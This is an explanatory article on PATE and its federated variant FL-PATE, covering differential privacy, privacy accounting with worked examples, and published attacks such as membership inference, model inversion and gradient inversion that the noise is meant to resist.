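# Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), its federated version FL-PATE, and their protection against inversion attacks

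## Differential privacy, federated learning and the attacks at issue

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is a method for training a machine-learning model on sensitive data, such as medical records, so that the finished model reveals little about any one record. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. Many "teacher" models, each trained on a separate portion of the private data, vote on labels for public examples. The developer adds random noise to the votes and releases only a "student" model trained on the resulting labels. FL-PATE, which appeared at the Globecom conference in 2021, applies this idea to federated learning, where the data never leave the phones or hospitals that hold them. It adds the noise during the teachers' training instead of to their votes, which strongly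 affects which attackers the noise stops. Both methods rely on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far the output of a computation can depend on one person's data.

### How a trained model gives away its training data

A trained model's weights are numbers fitted to examples, and they often fit particular examples more closely than good performance on new ones requires. Papernot and colleagues note that even models that generalise well overfit on some training examples, so the weights implicitly store them. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) point out that some of this storage may be necessary for high accuracy.

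In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer is a single bit, the least an attacker can extract, but if the training data come from cancer patients, learning that a person's record was included reveals that they have cancer. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) assumed an attacker who could only send inputs to a model and read its predictions. The attacker trained a second model to recognise how those predictions differ between training inputs and new ones.

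Accuracy is a poor measure of a membership inference attack, because an attack that is right 55% of the time might be slightly better than a coin toss on everybody or nearly certain about a few people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore argued for measuring the share of members an attack finds (the true-positive rate) when it almost never mistakes a non-member for a member (a low false-positive rate). By that measure, one simple attack that looks only at the model's error on the record found 0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is worse than guessing. If members and non-members are equally common, an attack that finds 1% of members at the same false-positive rate correctly identifies about ten members for each non-member it mislabels. *LeakBoost* (2026) still uses this as its main measure.

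Model inversion uses a classifier to reconstruct an input from a label. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tested it on face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), using 400 photographs of 40 people. Their attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the model's labels, and can see how confident the model is that a given image shows that person. The attack starts with a blank image, calculates how each pixel should change to raise that confidence, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats. On the simplest of the three models they tested, the attack took 1.4 seconds on average.

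Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces by showing them to paid online workers next to five photographs. The workers had to pick the person or answer that the person was absent. For the simplest model, they were right 75% of the time, against just under 20% for random guessing, and they identified the victim in up to 87% of the cases where the victim's photograph was included. The two more complex networks produced blurrier faces and lower scores.

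The recovered face is an image typical of its class, not a copy of any training photograph. It counts as a breach because each class is one person; the same attack on a digit recogniser would produce a generic 7. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in their survey *Model Inversion Attacks* that attackers mostly recover representative examples like these. They also explain that the original attack does badly on deep networks because searching over raw pixels tends to produce unrecognisable images that still score highly. Later attacks instead search among the outputs of an image generator trained on public pictures.

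Another experiment by Fredrikson and colleagues shows that inversion can depend on who was in the training data. They attacked published decision trees (models that sort people by a series of questions) trained on survey answers, and tried to infer one sensitive answer, such as whether a respondent had cheated on a partner, from the person's other answers. The published trees included the number of training examples on each path. With those counts, the attack produced no false positives for people in the training data, but its precision was much worse for people outside it. Differential privacy limits what a record's presence reveals, so it limits inversion that exploits that presence but not inversion that exploits what the model must learn to work.

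Reconstructing a single record is the most demanding of the attacks. Balle and colleagues study an attacker who holds the released weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and who must produce the missing record. Nobody expects a real attacker to know this much. They assume it because a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

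For simple models such as logistic regression, the attacker can recover the unknown record by solving equations. At the end of exact training, the gradients of all the records cancel out, so the attacker can compute the gradients of the known records and deduce that of the unknown one. Neural networks require a cruder method. The attacker trains many models, each with a substitute image in place of the unknown one, then trains another network to predict the substitute image from a model's weights. This method recovered recognisable training images from classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

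The attack succeeds when the reconstruction error, for instance the average squared difference between pixels, is small, and how small it must be is a policy question. A readable licence plate is a breach even if the rest of the photograph is wrong. Balle and colleagues turned this into a formal property, reconstruction robustness, which *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) describes as a limit on the probability that the reconstruction is good. That probability is hard to interpret without a baseline for how well the attacker could have guessed before seeing the model.

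An attacker with a good reconstruction of the missing record can also infer membership by choosing whichever of two candidate records is closer to the reconstruction. A defence that prevents membership inference by this well-informed attacker therefore also prevents accurate reconstruction. The reverse is not true, since Balle and colleagues found that some noise levels too low to hide membership still protected the record's content.

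### Federated learning and gradient inversion

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with the participants, called clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, together with an algorithm called federated averaging. A server holds the current model and, in each round, sends it to a random selection of clients. Each of them trains it for a few passes over its own data and returns the new weights. The server then averages what comes back, in proportion to the number of examples each client holds:

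w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k are the weights from client k, n_k is its number of examples and n is the total. For three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records, n_k/n would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

Averaging the weights of neural networks often doesn't work. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 examples. Averaging their weights gave a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but a model better than either when they had started from the same ones. Federated averaging restarts every client from the same weights in each round. In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client computes and sends a single gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce its error.

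Federated learning leaves the data where they are, but the updates it sends carry information about them. McMahan and colleagues give a simple example. If a model has one input per word, the non-zero entries of a phone's gradient reveal exactly which words its owner typed. Images are harder to recover, but they can leak in the same way. For a neuron in a network's first layer, the gradient of its weights is the input image multiplied by some number, and the gradient of its bias (a constant the neuron adds) is that same number. If only one image in the batch activated the neuron, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the image exactly.

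Gradient inversion can also recover data from gradients where simple division does not work. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), the attacker, typically the server, knows the model and the gradient a client sent. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the noise until the two gradients match. The result is close to the client's data. The attack needs no prior knowledge of the data. Researchers measure the success of such attacks by how similar the recovered images are to the true ones, or by the share of a batch recovered above a similarity threshold.

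*The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey by Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), describes the limits of these attacks. Attackers recover fewer and worse images from larger batches. Federated averaging hides the intermediate training steps from the server, and one well-known attack on it had worked only on clients with up to eight images. A malicious server can recover more by altering the model it sends out, and one such attack recovered 55 of 64 images from a federated-averaging update.

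The literature does not use the term "model inversion" consistently. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, list papers that use it for inferring one missing field of a record, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) count gradient attacks as model inversion throughout *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*. Zhou and colleagues distinguish model inversion, where the attacker observes a trained model's outputs or weights, from gradient inversion, where the attacker observes training gradients. This division is more useful for federated methods, because the server that observes training and an outsider who obtains the finished model are different attackers, and noise that stops one may have no effect on the other.

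### Differential privacy

Differential privacy bounds what any attacker can learn, including by methods nobody has invented yet. The definition compares two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which are identical except for one unit of data: say, a hospital's file with and without one patient's record. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

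Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 10% chance without the patient's record has at most about an 11% chance with it.

The δ is an allowance for failure. Mironov (2017) warns in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that it can allow the guarantee either to weaken gradually in unlikely cases or to vanish, fully exposing the secret with probability δ. The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of people in the data. For MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, Papernot and colleagues used δ = 10⁻⁵, which is only a little below 1/60,000.

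The noise an algorithm needs depends on its sensitivity, the most its answer can change between neighbouring datasets. A count of diabetic patients has sensitivity 1. When the answer is a list of numbers, L1 sensitivity adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 sensitivity measures the straight-line distance between the two lists. If one voter switches candidates, two totals change by 1 each, so the L1 sensitivity is 2 and the L2 sensitivity is √2.

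The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the L1 sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 0.5, the diabetic count gets noise of scale 2, so it is off by two patients on average, and δ is zero. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise and always has δ above zero. For ε below 1, it satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the standard deviation σ is above √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂/ε, where Δ₂ is the L2 sensitivity. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the same count needs σ of about 9.7, much more noise than the Laplace mechanism adds. The Gaussian mechanism is better for long lists of counts because its noise depends on the L2 sensitivity. If a record can change 100 counts by 1 each, the L1 sensitivity is 100 and the L2 sensitivity is only 10.

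Two properties make these mechanisms usable as building blocks. The first is post-processing, which means that anyone may round the noisy count, plot it or train a model on it without weakening the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the data. PATE's student is post-processing of noisy labels. The second is composition. The ε values of separate releases add up, so two counts at ε = 0.5 each use 1 in total, and people speak of a privacy budget. Advanced composition theorems give smaller totals if some δ is allowed. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, plain addition gives 10, and the standard advanced theorem gives about 5.9 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

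Even the advanced theorem is wasteful with Gaussian noise. A single Gaussian release satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and picking one pair throws the rest away. Mironov's remedy is Rényi differential privacy (RDP). Let P and Q be the probability distributions of the output on two neighbouring datasets. Pure differential privacy limits the largest value of the ratio P(x)/Q(x), while RDP limits an average of its powers. An algorithm is (α, r)-RDP, for an order α above 1, if for all neighbours

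(1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α] ≤ r

where the average E is over outputs x drawn from Q. A higher α gives more weight to the rare outputs that betray most, and in the limit of infinite α the definition becomes pure ε-differential privacy. Costs at the same order simply add. A Gaussian release with sensitivity 1 costs α/(2σ²).

To get back to the familiar form, Mironov proved that an (α, r)-RDP algorithm is also (ε, δ)-differentially private for any δ between 0 and 1, with

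ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

One can try every α and keep the smallest ε. For example, if there are 100 Gaussian releases of sensitivity 1 with σ = 20, and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Rényi bound at order α is α/800 for each release and α/8 for all 100 together. The best order is near 10.6, which gives an ε of about 2.5. Converting each release to an (ε, δ) pair and then applying the advanced composition theorem gives an ε of about 24 for the same noise.

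*Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) improved the conversion to r + ln((α − 1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α − 1), which lowers the 2.5 to about 2.2. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of both rules in the proof assistant Isabelle.

### What a given ε lets an attacker conclude

Suppose an attacker knows every record in a dataset except one, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the missing record belongs to a certain person. A model trained on the dataset is then released. According to Mironov, pure differential privacy guarantees that the attacker's odds between two neighbouring datasets change by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the attacker sees or already knows.

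Papernot and colleagues reported ε = 2.04 for their student on MNIST and ε = 8.19 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Ignoring δ, ε = 2.04 means the attacker's odds can grow by a factor of at most about 7.7. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, which can rise to at most 7.7 to 99, or about 7%. At ε = 8.19 the factor is about 3,600, and the 1% can rise to about 97%.

The definition also limits how well membership inference can work, since the outputs that lead an attacker to answer "member" are one choice of S. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can identify at most about 0.8% of members when ε = 2.04, but the limit rises above 99.9% when ε = 8.19. These limits apply to the best possible attacker, and a real one may do far worse. But at ε = 8.19, the guarantee for SVHN rules out very little by itself, so any confidence in that model has to come from other evidence.

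### One record or one participant

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one unit of data. Neighbouring datasets differ in one training example under record-level privacy, and in all the data one participant holds under client-level privacy.

*DP-BREM* (2023) bases the choice of privacy level on the kind of federation. A phone usually holds one person's data, so the whole device needs protection. Record-level privacy protects each message individually, but one person may have typed thousands, and ε grows in proportion to the number of messages considered together. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one message becomes ε = 50 for 500 messages, which gives almost no protection. In a federation of hospitals, each record belongs to a different patient, so record-level privacy is the natural fit.

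Client-level privacy would also protect patients, since hiding a hospital's entire contribution hides everyone in it. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) explains why it is still a poor choice for hospitals. There are perhaps only five or ten of them, so each contributes a large part of what the model learns, and noise that masks one hospital's absence also masks much of the signal. Training on phones gains extra privacy because each round uses a random few of them, but hospitals typically take part in every round and don't get this benefit.

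Comparing ε values from the two settings therefore requires stating the unit of privacy for each. PATE's ε values of 2.04 and 8.19 are record-level, because Papernot and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one training example.

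## How PATE turns teachers' votes into private labels

A private record can influence PATE's student only through the labels that the teachers give to public examples, so PATE adds all of its noise at that point. The procedure that Papernot and colleagues propose runs as follows:

1. The developer splits the private data into n parts that have no records in common.
2. On each part, the developer trains one teacher with any learning method and no added noise.
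3. Every teacher classifies the same unlabelled public example, and the developer counts the votes for each class.
4. The developer adds a separate random number to each count.
5. The class with the highest noisy count becomes the example's label. The counts themselves stay secret.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of public examples, the developer trains the student on the results.

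In symbols, the label for a public example x is

label(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

where n_j(x) is the number of teachers that choose class j, and argmax picks the class with the largest total. Lap(1/γ) is a fresh draw from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/γ for each class. At γ = 0.05, the noise averages 20 votes. The name LNMax for this rule comes from *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) by Papernot, Song and colleagues, who replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise because very large draws are rarer.

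### One record, one vote

Each teacher trains on a separate part of the data, so a single record can affect only one teacher's vote. If all the teachers trained on all the data, one record could change every vote. As Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz (2023) explain in *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling*, adding, removing or replacing a record can at most move that teacher's vote from one class to another. This lowers one class's count by 1 and raises another's by 1.

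This argument requires that a change to one record leaves the other records with the same teachers. Sorting the records and cutting the list into equal lengths would violate this requirement, because removing the first record could move a record across each later boundary. Assigning each record to a teacher by the record's own identifier avoids the problem.

A person whose records are split among several teachers can change several votes, so the developer should assign all of one person's records to the same teacher.

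The privacy proof makes no assumption about how the teachers learn. Papernot and colleagues call their analysis pessimistic because it allows one changed record to alter a teacher's predictions arbitrarily. The teachers can therefore be neural networks, decision trees or a mixture, and the data need not be split among them at random. Papernot and colleagues state the guarantee for a single training example, but the same bound protects all of a teacher's training data, because each teacher has one vote on each public example no matter how much of its data changes. If each teacher belongs to a different hospital, this gives client-level privacy.

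### Why the votes need noise

Without noise, the label can depend on one record. Suppose 250 teachers split 88, 87 and 75 between three classes. If one teacher moves from the leading class to the second, the totals become 87, 88 and 75, and the label changes. An attacker who knew every other record could work out the other 249 votes, then infer the last one with certainty from the label. Differential privacy with a finite ε doesn't allow one record to change an outcome from impossible to certain, unless δ is 1.

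The right amount of noise depends on the number of teachers. Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and noise of scale 20 in their main experiments on handwritten digits and house numbers. If only ten teachers were choosing among ten digits, the same noise would let the correct digit win only about 16% of the time even when the vote was unanimous, against 10% for a random pick. More teachers allow more noise, but each gets less data. With 250 teachers, each gets 240 of the 60,000 training digits in MNIST.

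Consider a public image on which 250 teachers cast 200, 30 and 20 votes for three of the ten classes and none for the other seven, with γ = 0.05. The gap of 170 votes between the top two is realistic, since Papernot and colleagues found average gaps above 60% of the number of teachers. They also give a formula for the chance that a class trailing by g votes overtakes the leader once both have noise:

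(2 + γg) / (4 · e^(γg))

For the class with 30 votes, γg is 8.5 and the chance is about 0.05%. Adding the chances for all nine trailing classes shows that the chance of a wrong winner is at most 0.18%. More than half of that comes from the seven classes with no votes, because each gets its own noise draw, which could be very large. Tasks with many classes therefore tend to need more teachers.

If one teacher switches its vote from the leading class to the second, the votes become 199, 31 and 20, and the upper limit on the chance of a wrong winner rises from 0.18% to 0.19%. The label almost certainly stays the same, and anyone who reads it learns almost nothing about the record behind the changed vote.

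When the votes split 90, 85 and 75 instead, the same noise often changes the winner. The leading class wins about 44% of the time, the second 34%, the third 19%, and the seven classes with no votes 3% between them. Moving one vote from the first class to the second changes the first two figures to about 42% and 36%. A win for the second class is therefore about 1.06 times as likely if the vote moved, which gives an attacker who sees it slight evidence of the move.

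The label for the close split is also poor for training, since more than half the time it isn't the class with the most votes. Papernot and colleagues later changed the rule so that the developer gives no label when the teachers disagree this much.

### Why one label costs at most 2γ

Papernot and colleagues state that each label satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2γ and δ = 0. This can be shown for any class, such as the digit 3, by fixing the noise on the other nine counts. The 3 then wins if its own noise exceeds t, the amount needed to bring its count level with the highest noisy count among the other digits.

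Then change one record. At most one vote moves, so the count for 3 changes by at most 1, and so does the highest rival count. The noise that 3 needs can therefore rise to t + 2 at most. Laplace noise of scale 1/γ has the property that

Pr[noise > t + 2] ≥ e^(−2γ) · Pr[noise > t]

so the chance that 3 wins cannot fall by more than a factor of e^(2γ). Swapping the two datasets shows that it cannot rise by more than that factor either. This is true whatever the noise on the other counts happens to be, so it is also true on average over that noise. The same reasoning applies to every class, which gives the full guarantee. Smith (2023) suggests this approach, fixing the noise on the other options, in *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*, a set of lecture notes on the general problem of privately choosing the option with the highest score.

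The privacy bound has a factor of 2 because a changed record can move one teacher's vote, lowering one class's count by 1 and raising another's by 1. If the change could only add a vote, the bound would be γ.

At γ = 0.05, the privacy loss is at most 0.1, so moving one vote can change the chance of any label by a factor of at most 1.105. In the lopsided example, moving one vote raised the chance that the second class overtakes the first from 0.053% to 0.058%, a factor of 1.095. This is close to the limit, but the second class almost never overtakes the first. PATE's privacy accounting can therefore assign a privacy loss below 2γ to labels on which the teachers strongly agree.

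The scale of the noise is 1/γ, so a large γ means little noise, accurate labels and weak privacy. Where Papernot and colleagues introduce their formula in the 2016 paper, they mistakenly write that a large γ gives strong privacy but can make the labels less accurate. Their analysis later in the paper has the relationship right. They also give the privacy loss of a label with noise of scale 20 as ε = 0.05, but 0.05 is the value of γ, and their own theorem gives 0.1. They calculate the totals for a whole student from 2γ, so those don't contain this error.

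### Why the counts stay secret

In some elections, keeping the totals secret greatly reduces the noise that privacy requires. Smith gives the example of a vote on a mascot's name, in which each person may approve as many names as they like. With 100 names, one person can change 100 totals, so publishing them all at ε = 0.5 would require Laplace noise of scale 200. For publishing only the winner, noise of scale 4 is enough.

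In PATE, publishing only the winning class doesn't lower the worst-case privacy loss, because each teacher votes for a single class. Moving one vote to another class changes the counts by 2 in total, so publishing all ten noisy counts would also have a worst-case loss of 2γ. Keeping the counts secret helps when the teachers agree. On the image with 200 votes for one class, the winner is nearly always the same with or without a given record, while a changed vote would shift the noisy counts however large the majority.

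Papernot and colleagues considered giving the student the teachers' combined probabilities for every class instead of only the winning class. They trained one student on the winning classes and others on the probabilities, using 50 teachers trained to recognize house numbers and adding no noise. The probabilities made the student more accurate, but the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the extra privacy loss.

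### What the student is for

If users queried the noisy ensemble directly instead of a student, each answer would add up to 0.1 to the privacy loss at γ = 0.05, and a popular service gives millions of answers. A user could also submit the same image 10,000 times. Because every answer has fresh noise, the share of answers for each class would settle near 44%, 34% and 19% in the close example, and the user could work out the vote counts almost exactly from those shares. The developer would have to add more noise for every expected question or stop answering.

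The ensemble also gives no protection if an attacker obtains the teachers. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) gives an intuitive argument for trusting an ensemble's answers. If 100 models trained on separate pictures all label an image as a cat, the answer probably does not depend on any one of those pictures. But this reasoning applies only to attackers who submit inputs and read answers. The teachers are trained without noise on small amounts of private data, so an attacker who could inspect their weights could try any attack that works on unprotected models. Such access is realistic when a model runs on a phone or computer that the attacker controls.

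The student solves both problems. It learns from a fixed number of labels, so the privacy loss stops growing once the developer has the last one. Using the student, or even publishing its weights, is post-processing and adds no further privacy loss. The developer can then delete the teachers.

Each label adds to the privacy loss, so the student should learn as much as possible from a few. In the digit experiment, Papernot and colleagues gave the student 9,000 public images and had the teachers label only 100. The student learned from the rest through semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. Their version, PATE-G, uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces artificial images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

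In PATE-G, the second model is the student. It is trained to put each labelled image in its correct digit class, each unlabelled real image in any of the ten digit classes, and each artificial image in an eleventh class. The student learns what digits look like in general from the unlabelled images, and which group of images is which digit from the 100 labels. Papernot and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for why this works so well.

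They also tried methods for choosing which images to label. The best method asked the teachers first about the images on which the student was least confident. For the same number of labels, this made the student 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than labelling arbitrary images, but PATE-G did better still.

PATE needs public examples that resemble the private ones, and its privacy guarantee does not cover the public examples. Papernot and colleagues argue that such data often exist, including in medicine. In their digit experiment, however, the public images came from the MNIST test set, so they matched the private images very closely. A hospital whose patients differ from those in public datasets would find PATE harder to apply.

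### What PATE changed in earlier methods

The idea of dividing data, analysing the parts separately and combining the results privately is older than PATE. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011), the full version of a 2007 conference paper, describes a "sample and aggregate" method for publishing results such as the centres of clusters in a dataset. In a badly clustered dataset, moving one point can shift the centres a long way, so noise large enough for the worst case would hide the result. The method runs the analysis on many small random samples, combines the answers into one typical answer, and adds noise. When most samples give similar answers, one record can hardly change the combined answer, so the noise can be small.

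Like PATE, sample and aggregate can use any analysis as a black box. However, its samples can overlap, so one record may affect several answers. With m samples, Nissim and colleagues allow a record to appear in up to √m of them. PATE divides the data into parts that don't overlap, so each record appears in only one.

Pathak, Rane and Raj (2010) applied the idea to separate organisations in *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers*. Each organisation trains a logistic regression model on its own data. A cryptographic protocol then averages the models' weights and adds Laplace noise to produce the final model, so that no organisation sees another's model or can remove the noise. Averaging weights is impossible for decision trees or a mixture of model types, and it often fails for neural networks that started from different random weights.

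*Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (Hamm, Cao and Belkin, 2016) introduced the idea of transferring knowledge through public data. Each party trains a local classifier of any type, and these classifiers label public examples to train a single global classifier. Plain majority voting proved too sensitive to a single party. In the worst case, the other parties are tied on every public example, so one party decides all the labels and can reverse the global model. The noise needed to hide that party's influence does not shrink as more parties join.

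Hamm and colleagues therefore replaced the winning label with the fraction of votes for each class. With M parties, one vote changes a fraction by only 1/M, so the noise can be M times smaller. They add the noise once, to the weights of the global classifier, so labelling more public examples does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Their proof applies only to models for which they can calculate how far one vote can move the weights, which includes logistic regression but not neural networks.

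They also considered the rule PATE uses, which adds noise to the votes for each question and publishes the winner, but rejected it as impractical because the noise would have to grow in proportion to the number of questions. Their objection holds if the privacy losses from each question are simply added. Keeping 100 labels within a total ε of 2 would then require noise of scale 100, five times what Papernot and colleagues used. PATE made the rule practical by asking for few labels and by calculating their combined privacy loss more carefully. Because the noise is added to the votes, no one has to calculate how a vote affects the student's weights, and the student can be any kind of model.

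### Randomising the training labels instead

"Label noise" can also mean a different technique, in which the developer randomises the private records' own labels and then trains on them. This provides label differential privacy, which the 2023 guide *How to DP-fy ML* defines by treating datasets as neighbours if they differ only in the label of one record. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) states the underlying assumption that the features (everything in a record except the label) are public or harmless. For example, a shop might already know which advertisements a person saw and need to protect only whether the person bought the product.

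The simplest method, randomised response, was first used to ask embarrassing survey questions. With ten possible labels and ε = 2, the developer keeps each true label with about 45% probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other nine at random. No one who sees the result can be sure that a particular label is real, but the correct label is still the most common among similar records, so a model can learn from them. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) improves on this by using prior estimates of which labels are likely, which makes the noisy labels more accurate at the same ε. It also proves that protecting labels alone is easier than protecting whole records.

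Randomised response and PATE's vote noise protect different things. Suppose the private data are chest scans with diagnoses. Under randomised response, the developer trains the released model directly on the scans, so its weights may store details of them, and the guarantee covers only the diagnoses. In PATE, only the teachers train on the scans, and the noise on their votes limits what the student can reveal about both a scan and its diagnosis. The ε values of the two methods are therefore not comparable.

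PATE can also be used to protect only the labels. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* describes a version in which each teacher trains on the features of every record but only its own share of the labels. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) compares a label-only version of PATE with ALIBI, which adds Laplace noise to each training label. ALIBI is simpler, has a proven ε closer to its real privacy loss, and can reach accuracies that PATE could match only with much more data, but PATE appeared to leak less in tests with attacks.

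## How the privacy cost of many labels is counted

A PATE label with Laplace noise of scale 20 has a privacy loss of at most 2γ = 0.1, but a student needs a hundred labels or more. Adding up the losses gives ε = 10 for 100 labels and ε = 100 for 1,000, and a guarantee that weak is worthless. The advanced composition theorem does better. In the form that Papernot and colleagues use, the total for T labels is

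ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ))

With γ = 0.05, this gives an ε of about 5.8 for the 100 labels of the MNIST student at δ = 10⁻⁵, and about 26.6 for the 1,000 labels of the SVHN student at δ = 10⁻⁶. Papernot and colleagues report 2.04 and 8.19 for the same noise, number of labels and δ, because they calculate the privacy cost differently.

A small part of the improvement comes from a tighter way of adding up the privacy losses, which lowers ε from 5.8 to 5.3. The rest comes from using the teachers' actual votes, which makes ε depend on the private data and causes other problems.

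### The moments accountant

For a single label o, the privacy loss is

c(o) = ln( Pr[M(d) = o] / Pr[M(d′) = o] )

where M is the noisy vote, d is the real dataset and d′ is a neighbouring one. Take the close vote of 90, 85 and 75 from the previous section. The second class wins about 34% of the time, or 36% if one teacher moves its vote from the first class to the second. A label for the second class therefore has a privacy loss of ln(34/36), about −0.06. A label for the first class, which wins 44% or 42% of the time, has a loss of about +0.05. Over many labels, positive and negative losses partly cancel, so the total grows more slowly than the number of labels.

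Abadi and other researchers had introduced the moments accountant earlier in 2016 to track these losses when training neural networks with noise. Instead of the largest possible loss, it uses an average:

m(l) = ln E[e^(l·c(o))]

Here E is the average over the labels that M might produce from d, and l is a positive number called the order. A higher order gives more weight to rare labels with a large loss. The worst-case moment is the largest value of m(l) over all neighbouring datasets and all earlier labels.

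Moments of the same order add up from one label to the next. Once the developer has the total, any order gives a valid ε for a chosen δ:

ε = (total m(l) + ln(1/δ)) / l

The developer tries several orders and keeps the smallest result. This method is Rényi differential privacy in an older notation, since m(l) is l times the Rényi privacy parameter ε at order l + 1.

For LNMax, Papernot and colleagues use the bound m(l) ≤ 2γ²l(l + 1), which holds for any votes. At γ = 0.05 and order l = 5, the bound is 0.15 per label, or 15 for 100 labels. With ln(1/δ) = 11.5, ε is (15 + 11.5)/5 = 5.3. For the SVHN student, the best whole-number order is 2, which gives an ε of about 21.9 instead of 26.6. The reported ε is 8.19, and the votes account for the entire difference from 21.9.

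### A lower cost when the teachers agree

Suppose that one label, o*, is almost certain to win, and let q be an upper limit on the probability that any other label wins. Papernot and colleagues prove that

m(l) ≤ ln[ (1 − q) · ((1 − q) / (1 − e^(2γ)q))^l + q · e^(2γl) ]

One term inside the logarithm covers the case where o* wins, and the other covers the case where another label wins. Another label wins with a small probability, at most q, and the privacy loss is then at most 2γ, so this case contributes at most q · e^(2γl). Otherwise, o* wins. On the neighbouring dataset, the other labels together have a probability of at most e^(2γ)q, so o* still wins with probability at least 1 − e^(2γ)q. The ratio between the probabilities of o* on the two datasets is therefore very close to 1, and seeing o* reveals very little.

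The theorem applies only if q is below (e^(2γ) − 1)/(e^(4γ) − 1), which is about 0.475 at γ = 0.05. To find q, Papernot and colleagues use the formula from the previous section to add up the chances that each trailing class overtakes the leader. For each label, they then use the smaller of this theorem's bound and the bound that ignores the votes.

In the example with 200, 30 and 20 votes, q is about 0.0018. At order 8, the term for the likely label is 0.9997 and the term for the others is 0.0041, so the moment is ln(1.0038), or about 0.004. The bound that doesn't use the votes is 2 × 0.0025 × 8 × 9 = 0.36 at the same order, about 95 times as large.

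For the vote of 90, 85 and 75, the formula for q gives 0.44 for the second class, 0.32 for the third and a total of 0.13 for the seven classes with no votes. These add up to 0.89, far above the limit of 0.475, so the theorem doesn't apply and the label's privacy cost is the full 0.36. The table shows these two votes and two in between, all with 250 teachers, ten classes and γ = 0.05.

| Votes for the leading classes | Upper limit on q | Moment at order 8 |
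|---|---|---|
| 200, 30, 20 | 0.0018 | 0.004 |
| 175, 75 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| 155, 95 | 0.071 | 0.14 |
| 90, 85, 75 | 0.89 | 0.36 (no discount) |

At order 8, the reduction in privacy cost disappears once q reaches about 0.2, although the theorem still applies for q well above that. If only two classes receive votes, the leading class needs a lead of about 32 votes to reduce the cost at all.

A few contested labels can account for most of the total. If an MNIST student had 88 labels like the one in the first row and 12 like the one in the last, the 88 would add 0.33 to the total at order 8 and the 12 would add 4.32. That makes ε about 2.02, close to the 2.04 that Papernot and colleagues report, although the actual votes were surely more varied. Their accounting is also why ε grows more slowly than the number of labels, reaching 8.03 for 1,000 MNIST labels, about four times the figure for 100.

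The 2016 papers' experiments suggested that agreement among teachers lowers the privacy cost, but an upper bound can fall with agreement even if the true leakage doesn't. *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2020) proves that leakage, under a different measure, cannot rise as the votes become more concentrated. The measure assumes an attacker who knows every record except one, and it is how much a label improves the attacker's best chance of guessing anything about the missing record. The proof covers both Laplace and Gaussian noise.

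### A floor under the 2016 figures

Papernot and colleagues computed the moments only for whole-number orders up to 8. Even if the labels revealed nothing about the training data, ε could therefore not fall below ln(1/δ)/8, which is 1.44 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They report an ε of 1.44 for a student trained on 500 labels to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The match suggests that the teachers agreed so strongly that the labels added almost nothing to ε, and nearly all of it came from the limit on the order.

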